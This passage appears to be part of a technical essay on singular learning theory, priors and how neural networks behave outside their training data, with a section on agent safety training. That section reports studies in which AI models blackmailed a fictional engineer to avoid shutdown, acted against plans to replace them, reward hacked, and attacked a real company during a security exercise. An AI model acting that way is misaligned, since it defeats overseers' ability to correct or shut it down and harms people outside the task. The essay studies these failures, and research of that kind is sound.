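The result means that developers cannot tune a prior for safety in the usual ways. Sumio Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, notes that single parameters of a neural network have no concrete meaning, so knowledge about the source of the data does not determine a prior for them. Practitioners often choose a standard form, such as a normal distribution around zero, and adjust its width to reduce the free energy or the cross-validation error. If a developer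 does this for the small network, with one width for both parameters and plenty of data, the free energy is lowest when the standard deviation equals the size of $a$, which is 1. This width comes from the slope on $[0,1]$, not from anything about $b$, and it gives a 9.1% chance of a violation.

### Equivalent networks with different surroundings

In the small network, every value of $b$ leaves the same room for error in $a$. Other networks lack this feature, and then more data can change the chance of a violation among perfect fits. Consider

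$$f(x)=w_1w_2^2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)+10\,w_1\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5),$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ lie between 0 and 1. The training inputs are again spread evenly over $[0,1]$, and the correct response is now always zero, plus noise with variance 1/6. The second term is zero on the training inputs, so the average loss gap works out as

$$K(w)=w_1^2\,w_2^4.$$

A network fits the data perfectly if either parameter is zero. If $w_1=0$, the output is zero for every input, so the network is safe. If $w_2=0$, the output at $x=3$ is $15w_1$, which exceeds the limit of 5 when $w_1$ is above 1/3. We call the settings with $w_1=0$ the safe line, and those with $w_2=0$ and $w_1$ above 1/3 the unsafe line.

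However, $K$ rises more slowly near the unsafe line than near the safe line. Keeping $K$ below 0.0001 requires $w_1$ to be below 0.01 when $w_2=1$, but only requires $w_2$ to be below 0.1 when $w_1=1$. The band of good fits is therefore ten times as wide around the unsafe line. In general, the band where $K<\varepsilon$ has a width that shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ along the safe line and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ along the unsafe line, so their local learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. The ratio of the posterior weight near the unsafe line to the weight near the safe line therefore grows in proportion to $n^{1/4}$.

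The table compares the half of the safe line where $w_2$ is above 1/2 with the part of the unsafe line where $w_1$ is above 1/2, ignoring chance variation in the sample. The last column uses a prior that is zero on the unsafe line.

| Examples | Unsafe to safe, uniform prior | Unsafe to safe, prior proportional to $w_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 to 1 | 1 to 17 |
| 1 million | 19 to 1 | 1 to 55 |
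| 100 million | 60 to 1 | 1 to 175 |

The middle column is consistent with the proof of Proposition 1, in which more data never change the ratio between two equivalent settings, such as a point on the safe line and a point on the unsafe line. The weight in the table also includes the settings around each line, which are not exactly equivalent. As the data accumulate, more of these remain plausible near the unsafe line than near the safe one.

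The growing odds depend on how the architecture happens to connect behaviour on the support with behaviour off it, so they are not evidence that the unsafe networks are correct. If we replace $10w_1$ by $10w_2$ in the second term, the function on $[0,1]$ and the gap $K$ stay the same, but the settings with $w_2=0$ are now the safe ones, and more data increase the odds of safety by the same factor.

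Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one that fits the data slightly better. If the aligned solution has a lower loss by $\Delta\ell$ per example and a higher coefficient by $\Delta\lambda$, the simple solution has more posterior weight as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell},$$

ignoring smaller terms. With $\Delta\lambda=50$ and $\Delta\ell=0.001$, the aligned solution takes over after about 670,000 examples. If the two solutions differ only off the support, $\Delta\ell$ is zero and the aligned one never takes over. The odds against it then grow like $n^{50}$, so a developer who wants to correct them with a positive prior would need an absurdly strong one.

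### Priors that vanish on unsafe networks

The theorem that $\lambda$ does not depend on the prior assumes that the prior is positive at the best-fitting settings. Yoshinori Watanabe acknowledges that the theorem does not cover a prior that vanishes there. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) defines the coefficient in terms of both $K$ and the prior.

*On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) defines the local coefficient as the upper limit of the powers $s$ for which $K^{-s}$ has a finite integral under the prior. Near the unsafe line, $K$ behaves like $w_2^4$. With a uniform prior, the integral of $w_2^{-4s}$ near zero is finite when $4s<1$, which gives a coefficient of 1/4. With a prior proportional to $w_2^2$, the integral of $w_2^{2-4s}$ is finite when $4s-2<1$, which gives the new coefficient of 3/4. The safe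 line keeps its coefficient of 1/2, so the preference reverses, and the posterior weight near the unsafe line now falls relative to the weight near the safe line in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$.

This reduces accuracy. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) shows that the coefficient of a whole model is the lowest of its local coefficients. The example's coefficient therefore rises from 1/4 to 1/2, which doubles the expected extra loss on new data. Sumio Watanabe warns about the same effect in Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians commonly use when they want a prior free of personal opinion. Jeffreys' prior is zero at singular settings, which raises $\lambda$ to at least half the number of parameters and makes the generalization error much larger.

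The developer can use a prior that excludes every violating setting, rather than one that only fades out near a line. In the first network, a prior that is zero wherever $b>4/3$ makes the probability of a violation exactly zero at every $n$, because exact Bayesian learning gives zero posterior weight to any setting with zero prior weight. One of Yoshinori Watanabe's objections is that a vanishing prior gives only a strong bias and never an invariant. This is true of the $w_2^2$ prior, which leaves odds of 1 to 175 after 100 million examples, but not of one that is zero on every violating setting.

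A positive prior may also be enough in a small model. If the developer makes the unsafe line and its surroundings 1,000 times less likely than under the uniform prior, the odds become even only after about 8 trillion examples. We shouldn't count on this in a large model, as the $n^{50}$ case shows.

### The shape of the forbidden set

All of these priors required us to know which parameter settings are unsafe. For a rule such as "the agent never leaves its sandbox", the unsafe settings are those for which $B$ is true, and they form the *forbidden set*. Yoshinori Watanabe doubts that a prior could follow the shape of this set. A set is *semialgebraic* if finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, joined by "and", "or" and "not", describe it. The wider class of *semianalytic* sets allows convergent power series in place of polynomials near each point. Watanabe writes that forbidden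 sets are in general not even semianalytic.

This is false for a ReLU network of fixed size, a box-shaped region of inputs and a threshold on the output. Take the small network again, but let the position of its bend be a parameter $t$ too:

$$f(x)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(x)+b\,\mathrm{relu}(x-t)$$

By definition, $B$ is true when there is some $x$ in $[2,3]$ with an output above 5. The graph over this interval consists of straight pieces, so its highest point is at 2, at 3 or at the bend. $B$ is therefore true exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

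- $2a+b\,\mathrm{relu}(2-t)>5$
- $3a+b\,\mathrm{relu}(3-t)>5$
- $2\le t\le 3$ and $at>5$

The conditions now involve only the parameters, not the input $x$. This step is called *quantifier elimination*, and the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem shows that it works for every ReLU network of fixed size. The equation $y=\mathrm{relu}(z)$ means that either $z\ge 0$ and $y=z$, or $z<0$ and $y=0$. So $B$ is defined by the existence of an input and hidden values that satisfy a finite list of polynomial conditions, and the theorem converts any such statement into polynomial conditions on the parameters alone. The forbidden set is therefore semialgebraic, and so also semianalytic.

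Later in his paper, Yoshinori Watanabe defines $B$ for this case. He concedes that he has no concrete example of a forbidden set that is not semianalytic, and lists finding one as an "open target". He suspects that an example would involve *reachability*, the question of whether a system ever gets into some state.

He is right that reachability can produce such sets, even for a very simple agent. Suppose the agent has a single parameter $w$, between 0 and 2, which is the starting value of a counter that doubles at every step. The agent violates its requirement if the counter is ever strictly between 1 and 1.5. Then $w$ is forbidden if it lies between 1 and 1.5, between 0.5 and 0.75, between 0.25 and 0.375, and so on. These infinitely many separate intervals accumulate at zero, so the forbidden set is not semianalytic.

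The example depends on the agent running forever. If it stops after 1,000 steps, there are only 1,001 intervals, and the forbidden set is semialgebraic again. Even without a time limit, a developer could use a prior that is zero for every $w$ between 0 and 1.5. This simple prior would give no weight to any violating setting, but it would also exclude some safe settings, which make up a third of that range.

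If a network uses a smooth activation function such as tanh, its forbidden set need not be semialgebraic, but the set still has finitely many separate pieces when the parameters and inputs are bounded. In practice, the number of conditions becomes unmanageable as networks grow. Each hidden ReLU unit can be on or off, so 100 units allow up to $2^{100}$ combinations, and no one could write out the conditions for a large language model.

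In a 2022 review, Sumio Watanabe puts $K$ and the prior into simple form in the same coordinates, using a theorem that applies whenever the prior is an analytic function times a smooth positive one. This partly answers another objection, that the forbidden set will not line up with the coordinates that simplify $K$, which would prevent mathematicians from calculating $\lambda$. The theorem may not apply to a prior that drops abruptly to zero. The free energy would then be harder to calculate, but the posterior would still exist and would still give no weight to the excluded settings.

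### Knowing the set well enough to exclude it

Corollary 3 of *The Off-Support Barrier* is a better objection, and it does not depend on shape. Any prior that enforces safety has to treat safe and unsafe settings differently even when they are equivalent on the data. Yoshinori Watanabe concludes that designing the prior "reduces to 'possessing $B$'", so the prior moves the difficulty without reducing it.

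Suppose a prior $\varphi$ is zero on every unsafe parameter setting and positive on every safe one. Then anyone who can calculate $\varphi(w)$ can tell whether the network with parameters $w$ is safe by checking whether the result is zero. So a developer who can write down this prior already has a complete test for $B$.

A prior can enforce the requirement even if it also excludes some safe settings. For example, a prior that allows only values of $b$ between −1 and 1 enforces it, though it excludes the safe settings $b=1.2$ and $b=-5$. The developer therefore needs only a sufficient condition for safety, which may be much easier to find than an exact one. The corollary should say that the developer needs a test that never passes an unsafe network, though it may fail some safe ones.

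Someone who has such a test may not need the prior at all. If $S$ is the set of settings that pass, the posterior under a prior restricted to $S$ is proportional to

$$\text{likelihood}\times\varphi(w)\times\mathbf{1}[w\in S],$$

where the last factor is 1 for settings that pass and 0 for the others. The developer gets the same distribution by learning with the original prior and discarding every network that fails the test. With a 9.1% chance of a violation and an exact test, this takes 1.1 attempts on average. If only one network in 1,000 passes, it takes 1,000 attempts, and building the restriction into the training would be far cheaper. So the prior can save computation, but it cannot supply the missing knowledge about which networks are safe.

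The developer could instead train a classifier to recognize unsafe networks and build the prior from its scores. Yoshinori Watanabe objects that this puts a learned approximation of $B$ into the prior. It does, but an approximation can still help. Suppose the classifier passes every safe network and wrongly passes 5% of the unsafe ones, and the prior excludes the networks it rejects. The chance of a violation in the first example then falls from 9.1% to about 0.5%. This assumes that the 5% holds for the networks that training actually produces, but a classifier, like any other model, can be wrong outside its own training data. Training the main network on more examples will not correct the classifier's mistakes.

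Some requirements translate directly into restrictions on the parameters. In the first network, requiring $b\le 0$ guarantees that the output never exceeds $ax$, which is at most 3 in the region when $a=1$. Yoshinori Watanabe accepts that priors work for constraints of this kind, such as symmetry, low rank, and restrictions on sign or monotonicity. Nobody knows a comparable restriction on a language model's weights that would keep an agent in its sandbox. The priors developers do control, like weight decay and the distribution of starting values, act on the size of the model's parameters and have no known connection to passwords or proxies. Watanabe considers the choice of training data the strongest prior a developer has in practice.

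### Priors and gradient descent

His remaining objection is that the $\lambda\log n$ effect describes Bayesian learning with very large samples, whereas developers train by gradient descent on finite ones, and gradient descent can reach settings to which a prior gives zero weight. The two-line example supports this objection. If a developer minimizes $K=w_1^2w_2^4$ in very small steps, the quantity $2w_1^2-w_2^2$ stays constant because both of its terms fall at the same rate. Training therefore ends with $w_2=0$ if this quantity starts positive and with $w_1=0$ if it starts negative. About 65% of runs end with $w_2=0$ when starting values are spread evenly over the square, regardless of the number of examples. The growth by $n^{1/4}$ does not occur, and a prior proportional to $w_2^2$ makes no difference because training doesn't use it.

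The developer can include the prior in ordinary training by adding $-\tfrac{1}{n}\log\varphi(w)$ to the average loss, as weight decay does for a normal prior. In the example this adds $-\tfrac{2}{n}\log w_2$, which pushes $w_2$ away from zero. But the push weakens as $n$ grows, so with many examples training may stop long before the network has moved away from the unsafe line. A prior that works well in Bayesian theory can thus be almost useless in ordinary training. A hard restriction on the parameters, such as resetting $b$ to 1 whenever it rises above 1, does not weaken as $n$ grows.

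### Taking the prior from human judgement

If the prior has to contain knowledge that the training data lack, people could supply it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this in *Learning the prior* (2020). He starts from a set $D$ of questions with known answers, such as forecasts for past years, and a set $D^*$ of new questions of a different kind, such as forecasts for coming years. When a network is trained on $D$, its architecture and training method determine how it extends its answers to $D^*$. Christiano regards this as a strange prior that is unlikely to match human beliefs, and he sees the mismatch as a safety problem.

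He would have people decide how the lessons of $D$ carry over to $D^*$. The procedure has three steps:

1. Search for a body of background material $Z$, such as a few pages of assumptions and models, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the answers in $D$.
2. Draw a random sample from $D^*$ and have people answer those questions with the help of $Z$.
3. Train a network to imitate these answers, and use it for the rest of $D^*$.

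The network then only has to extend its answers to further questions from the same distribution. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an essay that works through the proposal, writes the search for $Z$ as maximizing

$$\sum_{i}\log P(y_i\mid x_i,Z)+\log P(Z),$$

where both probabilities are human judgements. The sum measures how well a person who accepts $Z$ would predict the known answers, and the last term how plausible that person found $Z$ before seeing them.

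In the small network, two candidates for $Z$ are "the output equals the input" and "the output equals the input up to 1.5 and then rises 11 times as fast", which corresponds to $b=10$. Both predict the data on $[0,1]$ equally well, so the choice between them depends only on $P(Z)$. If people consider the second candidate 1,000 times less plausible, it stays that much less probable however much data from $[0,1]$ arrive. People who accept the first candidate would answer 3 for the input 3, and training on that answer adds the input 3 to the training distribution's support.

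The proposal is consistent with Corollary 3, because human judgement supplies the knowledge the data lack. But it works only for questions the developer knows to include in $D^*$. If the sample contains no situations involving passwords, nobody will be asked what the agent should do with a password.

Rare failures also remain possible. In the discussion of the post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that trains on $N$ human answers and then answers $10N$ more questions. On each question, in training or afterwards, it gives a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$. Such a model has about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe in training and a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method only limits average quality, and said that something like adversarial training would have to address rare failures. But he argued that without human answers for $D^*$,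 a developer would not know which behaviour to train against.

The most serious difficulty is the size of $Z$. For people to compete with an ordinary network, the background material in $Z$ must cover roughly everything the network would have learned from $D$. Christiano suggested that another model could hold a very large $Z$ and show people the relevant parts. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that this might be enough for answering a question, since a person identifying one dog's breed needs only the material on similar dogs. Judging $P(Z)$ is harder because it requires assessing all of $Z$, and a false or dangerous assumption could be in a part that nobody looks at.

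Christiano later became less optimistic about compressing $Z$, and thought it might have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". Geoffrey Irving, who has also worked on the idea, considered this a likely endpoint too. People would then have to judge the plausibility of something very close to the parameters, which is the task that made the prior hard to write. Christiano decided to set the size problem aside temporarily and work on the case where people have enough time to read all of $Z$.

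## How trained networks behave where they had no data

The main reply to *The Off-Support Barrier* is that a trained network's off-support behaviour can be predictable even though the data do not determine it. The architecture, training method and data together make some continuations much more likely than others, a tendency called *inductive bias*. In the small network $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(x)+b\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$, data on $[0,1]$ do not constrain $b$. But many developers train with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If each step multiplies $b$ by 0.999, a starting value of 10 falls below 0.001 within 10,000 steps, because the data have no effect on $b$ that could counter the decay. The output at $x=3$ is then close to 3, under the limit of 5.

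This is compatible with Proposition 1, which is about what data can distinguish. But if inductive bias reliably led to safe networks, an off-support requirement could hold in practice without any data as evidence for it. For that to happen, off-support behaviour would have to be both consistent across training runs and safe.

### Differences between identical training runs

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger pretrained model, BiT, that differed only in the last stage of training. They tested both groups on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies, in percentage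 points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies shared a 56-point drop in accuracy on pixelated images. Their scores varied little compared with that drop, so one copy's accuracy on pixelated images is a fairly good guide to another's. D'Amour and colleagues emphasize the variation, which was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on standard ones. A copy's standard score was also little help in predicting its scores on the distorted images.

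Individual answers were less consistent. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of standard photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs, partly because most of their answers on ObjectNet were wrong. This matters for safety because a requirement that a system never do something depends on individual answers, and a stable average can hide large changes in those answers.

The researchers found a similar problem in a medical model that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Copies that differed only in their random seed varied more on images from a camera type missing from training. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on the familiar cameras but differed clearly on the new one.

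### Consistent pursuit of the wrong goal

Agents can also behave consistently in new situations and still do the wrong thing. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to cross a level full of obstacles and earns reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. The result was the same across several random seeds.

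The agents' scores could easily make this failure look like partial success. In another experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training collected the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. Running right is simpler than finding a coin, and it earned the same reward in training. In another of their experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They picked the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had established whether colour or shape mattered.

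A little variety in training can reverse the preference for running right. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the CoinRun agents did much better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in testing. Varying the coin's position made running right a worse strategy in training, and the strategy that replaced it also worked for coins further left, which were outside the support of the training distribution.

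How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese appeared within a region in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to make that region quite large before the agent stopped relying on location.

### How data shape a network's internal structure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that two networks with the same training loss can generalize differently because they compute their answers in different ways. On their account, patterns in the data affect the loss at different parameter settings, which guides training towards particular internal structures, and these structures determine how the network behaves on new inputs. The evidence comes mainly from small models, such as small language models that first learn which words tend to follow each other and later learn to match nested brackets.

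They also argue that even a perfect specification may not be enough, because Bayesian learning can favour a simple, misaligned solution over a complex, aligned one that fits slightly better. With $\Delta\ell$ and $\Delta\lambda$ again for the differences in loss and learning coefficient, the logarithm of the posterior odds for the misaligned solution is roughly

$$\Delta\lambda\,\log n-\Delta\ell\; n.$$

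With $\Delta\lambda=10$ and $\Delta\ell=0.001$, the odds change as follows.

| Examples $n$ | Log-odds for the misaligned solution |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 82 |
| 100,000 | 15 |
| 117,000 | About 0 |
| 200,000 | −78 |

Adding data strengthens the preference for the misaligned solution up to 10,000 examples. At 100,000 examples, the odds still favor that solution by nearly 4 million to one, but it is no longer preferred after about 117,000.

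The same formula applies to rare situations. If the misaligned solution has a loss higher by 1, but only in situations that occur once in a million examples, then $\Delta\ell$ is one millionth. The aligned solution takes over after about 190 million examples, which include about 190 of the rare situations. So a developer may need far more than one example that distinguishes the two solutions, even though a single example brings the situation into the training set.

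These numbers are invented, and the formula describes Bayesian learning, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment in which transformers trained by gradient descent also moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one. The simpler solution generalized there, while the complex one memorized its training tasks, so a preference for simplicity helped. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) likewise argues that the features a network prefers depend on the amount of training data, and that this affects how it performs outside its training distribution.

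### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

This account treats a lower learning coefficient as a sign of a simpler solution. In a 2023 essay, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the alignment researcher Joar Skalse argued that the two need not go together, so the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalize. His example is a model of polynomials with 15 parameters:

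$$f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x^3+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}x^4$$

The only training example has input 1 and response 1, so the constant function $f(x)=1$ and $f(x)=x^4$ both fit. Skalse considered the constant the more sensible guess, but argued that the learning coefficient favours more complex solutions like $x^4$, because more changes to their parameters leave the function unchanged.

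The calculation does not support this particular example. If the inputs cover an interval, each of the polynomial's five terms adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, whether its parameters must multiply to 0 or to 1, so both solutions have a coefficient of 5/2. The multiplicity $m$, which breaks the tie, is 11 for the constant and 7 for $x^4$, so it slightly favours the constant. If the only possible input is 1, both solutions have a coefficient of 1/2.

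Skalse's general point still holds. In the earlier network, where the perfect fits formed a safe line and an unsafe line, a small change to the architecture switched which solutions had the lower coefficient.

In the discussion of the essay, Daniel Murfet agreed that someone could build a model in which the more complex function has the lower coefficient. He said the coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a given model, which is different from the length of the shortest program for the function. He also agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Skalse later added a note to the essay saying that Murfet had clarified his point very well.

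Another reply, *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores how parameters map to functions. Foré pointed out that the learning coefficient depends on this map, the data distribution and the prior, and that it gives the expected error of Bayesian learning on new examples. This is correct, but that error is an average over the training distribution, so inputs outside its support don't affect it.

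Skalse's own explanation is more relevant to off-support behaviour because it applies to the whole function, including the part outside the support. He argues that if we choose a network's parameters at random, functions with short descriptions are exponentially more likely, and that gradient descent roughly resembles random sampling from the parameters that fit the data. Suppose a rule with a special exception for passwords takes 10 more bits to describe than the same rule without it. Training would then produce the exception about 1,000 times less often, even if the agent needs it to be safe. Skalse presents this account only as a first approximation, and says researchers still don't know exactly which measure of complexity networks minimize.

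#### A bound that holds outside the training distribution

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) bounds the prediction error of Bayesian learning with neural networks, including outside the training distribution. A simple bound of the same general kind shows why this result need not contradict Proposition 1. Suppose the correct network has prior weight $\psi$, and a Bayesian learner sees the correct response after each prediction. Over any sequence of inputs, the learner's total loss then exceeds the correct network's by at most $\log(1/\psi)$.

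If $\psi$ is one in a million, the limit on total error is about 13.8. The learner could give the correct action in the first password situation a probability of only 1 in 1,000, adding 6.9 to its total error, and still stay within the limit. The limit therefore restricts how often the learner can be badly wrong, but does not rule out a violation the first time a situation occurs, as a "never" requirement must.

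### Choosing data to change off-support behaviour

If training data shape what a network does outside the support of the training distribution, a developer might be able to work backwards from the desired behaviour to the data. Yoshinori Watanabe argues that singular learning theory provides no way to derive a prior from a safety constraint. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, propose a way to work backwards to the training data instead.

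Their method starts by measuring how each kind of training example affects a network's internal structure. Let $\mu$ be a list of measurements of that structure and $h$ a list of weights on different kinds of examples. For small changes,

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,$$

where the entries of the matrix $\chi$, called *susceptibilities*, give the effect of each weight on each measurement. To obtain a desired change in structure, the developer inverts this relation:

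$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest weight change that produces the target, if the target is achievable. Some targets are unachievable because no weight change affects the relevant structure.

Wang and Murfet first tested this on the *induction circuit*, a mechanism that continues repeated text, such as by predicting "cat" after "the" if "the cat" appeared earlier. They used a language model with 3 million parameters and changed the weight on the words most closely associated with the circuit. The circuit hardly formed when the weight was zero, and it formed earlier and worked more strongly when the weight was two or four. Models with normal weights usually had one attention head that completes the circuit, while those with a weight of four often had three.

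#### Two rules for parentheses

Their second experiment is closer to a safety requirement. Small transformers learned to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is badly nested, such as ")(". A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the two kinds of parentheses. Testing it on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

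Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models to find strings that affected the learning coefficients of the two solutions differently, and identified two types. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings, such as "))(())", are badly nested and two parentheses away from having equal numbers of opening and closing ones. Both rules reject both types, so adding more of these strings does not directly teach a model which rule to use. The researchers trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

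| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More almost nested strings | 0.4% |
| More almost equal strings | 49.7% |

Adding almost nested strings made all 100 models learn the counting rule. Adding almost equal strings shifted the models towards the nesting rule, but many still learned to count. Wang and Murfet expected the almost equal strings to raise the learning coefficient of the counting solution, but these strings lowered the coefficients of both solutions, and lowered the nesting solution's more. The researchers suggest that the changes may have been too large for an approximation that assumes small ones.

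The experiment is good evidence against Yoshinori Watanabe's claim that reweighting is ineffective for properties defined on inputs outside the training distribution. Adding strings that do not distinguish the two rules greatly changed how the models handled strings that had probability zero in training.

Wang and Murfet's method is a weaker answer to his claim that there is no route back from a constraint. They found an approximate route from a desired internal change to the training data, but they already had models that followed each rule and had told them apart by testing them on the excluded strings. A developer who has those strings and knows the correct answers could add them to the training data. The method would be more useful if developers could recognize an unsafe solution from its internal structure, without such a test. Wang and Murfet say that the link between their measurements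 and safety properties needs further study, and that the measurements take a lot of computation even for small models.

### Safety training in unfamiliar situations

Language models are used in many kinds of situation that their safety training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated a failure of this kind at Anthropic. Nearly all the safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tool use. Such training had been enough for earlier models, which were used mainly in chats. But when tested as agents, Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

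The researchers think the misbehavior came mainly from a gap in the safety training, which led the models to fall back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. One model misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Although the safety data had a gap, the model's other training data probably included many stories in which an AI misbehaves.

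They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training and measured how often it took a harmful action in three such tests.

| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same scenarios, with more reasoning about values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of this reasoning data | 85 million | 1% |
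| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the best of the other datasets with a small fraction of the text, even though in these examples the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The quality of the answers was crucial, and the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave).

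Another disadvantage of training on scenarios like the tests is that it can improve the test results more than the behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

#### The same examples with different lessons

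Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed more directly that earlier training affects what a model learns from later examples. They trained two copies of a language model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in areas like art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

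The documents therefore acted much like a prior for the next stage of training. The chats were consistent with either price or nationality mattering, so the documents determined which one the models learned. But the two models did not have the same training data overall, and someone had to write down the intended reason.

Li and colleagues also used documents that explained why an AI should accept being replaced. They combined these with example conversations and tested the models as agents that had discovered a plan to replace them. The comparison method left out the documents and used conversations that included the model's reasoning.

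| Model | Harmful actions before | Conversations with reasoning | Documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations did nearly as well alone. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached a similarly low rate without the documents, so the documents may help that model mainly by reducing how much other training it needs.

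These results are strong evidence that safety training can carry over to situations unlike its examples. But they fall well short of showing that a model will never behave unsafely, and each test covers only a few kinds of harm. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages it. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company in a cybersecurity exercise because it assumed the exercise permitted the attack.

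### When the likely continuation is safe

Weight decay made the small network safe because continuing the line $y=x$ to $x=3$ happens to stay below the limit of 5. If the limit were 2.5, the same inductive bias would produce an unsafe network. A safe network would then need $b$ to be $-1/3$ or lower, so that the output rises more slowly after $x=1.5$, and neither the data nor weight decay favours that change in slope.

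Many requirements for agents are of the second kind, because they require the agent to stop doing something that worked in training. In the toy agent's records, the engineers acted immediately on 90% of edit requests. The simplest way to extend this pattern may be to act immediately in 90% of all situations, including when the agent finds a password.

The outcome could be different if the records showed a pattern in when the engineers asked. Suppose they asked before every edit that affected other people's work and before no others. A rule of asking before affecting other people would then predict every record of an edit request, while a fixed 10% chance of asking has a loss of 0.325 per edit request, or 0.26 per training example. Even if the first rule had a learning coefficient higher by 10, it would be favored after roughly 200 examples. An agent following it would also ask before logging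 in to someone else's server, although no password ever appeared in training.

The records would still fit a narrower rule equally well, such as asking before editing shared files. That rule does not cover passwords, and the developer cannot tell from the records which rule the agent has learned.

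## Learners that abstain where the data leaves the answer open

A developer who can't tell which of two rules an agent has learned can build a learner that keeps both. The learner acts when every rule that fits the data leads to the same action, and otherwise abstains by asking a person or doing nothing. It therefore doesn't have to guess which rule is right outside the training distribution. "Ask before editing shared files" and "ask before affecting other people" fit the toy agent's records equally well, but they differ on the password, so the agent would ask its user.

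In the small network $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(x)+b\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1.5)$, data on $[0,1]$ fix $a=1$, and the learner keeps every value of $b$.

| Input | Outputs of the networks that fit | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 for every $b$ | Answers 0.8 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 for every $b$ | Answers 1.3 |
| 3 | $3+1.5b$, which could be any number | Abstains |

The input 1.3 is outside the support, but the model family determines the answer there. Proposition 1 still holds, since the data give no information about $b$, but the learner's behaviour no longer depends on $b$. If the architecture keeps $b$ between −1 and 1, the possible outputs at $x=3$ range from 1.5 to 4.5. The learner still cannot predict the output, but it can establish that the output is below the limit of 5.

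### How often the learner has to abstain

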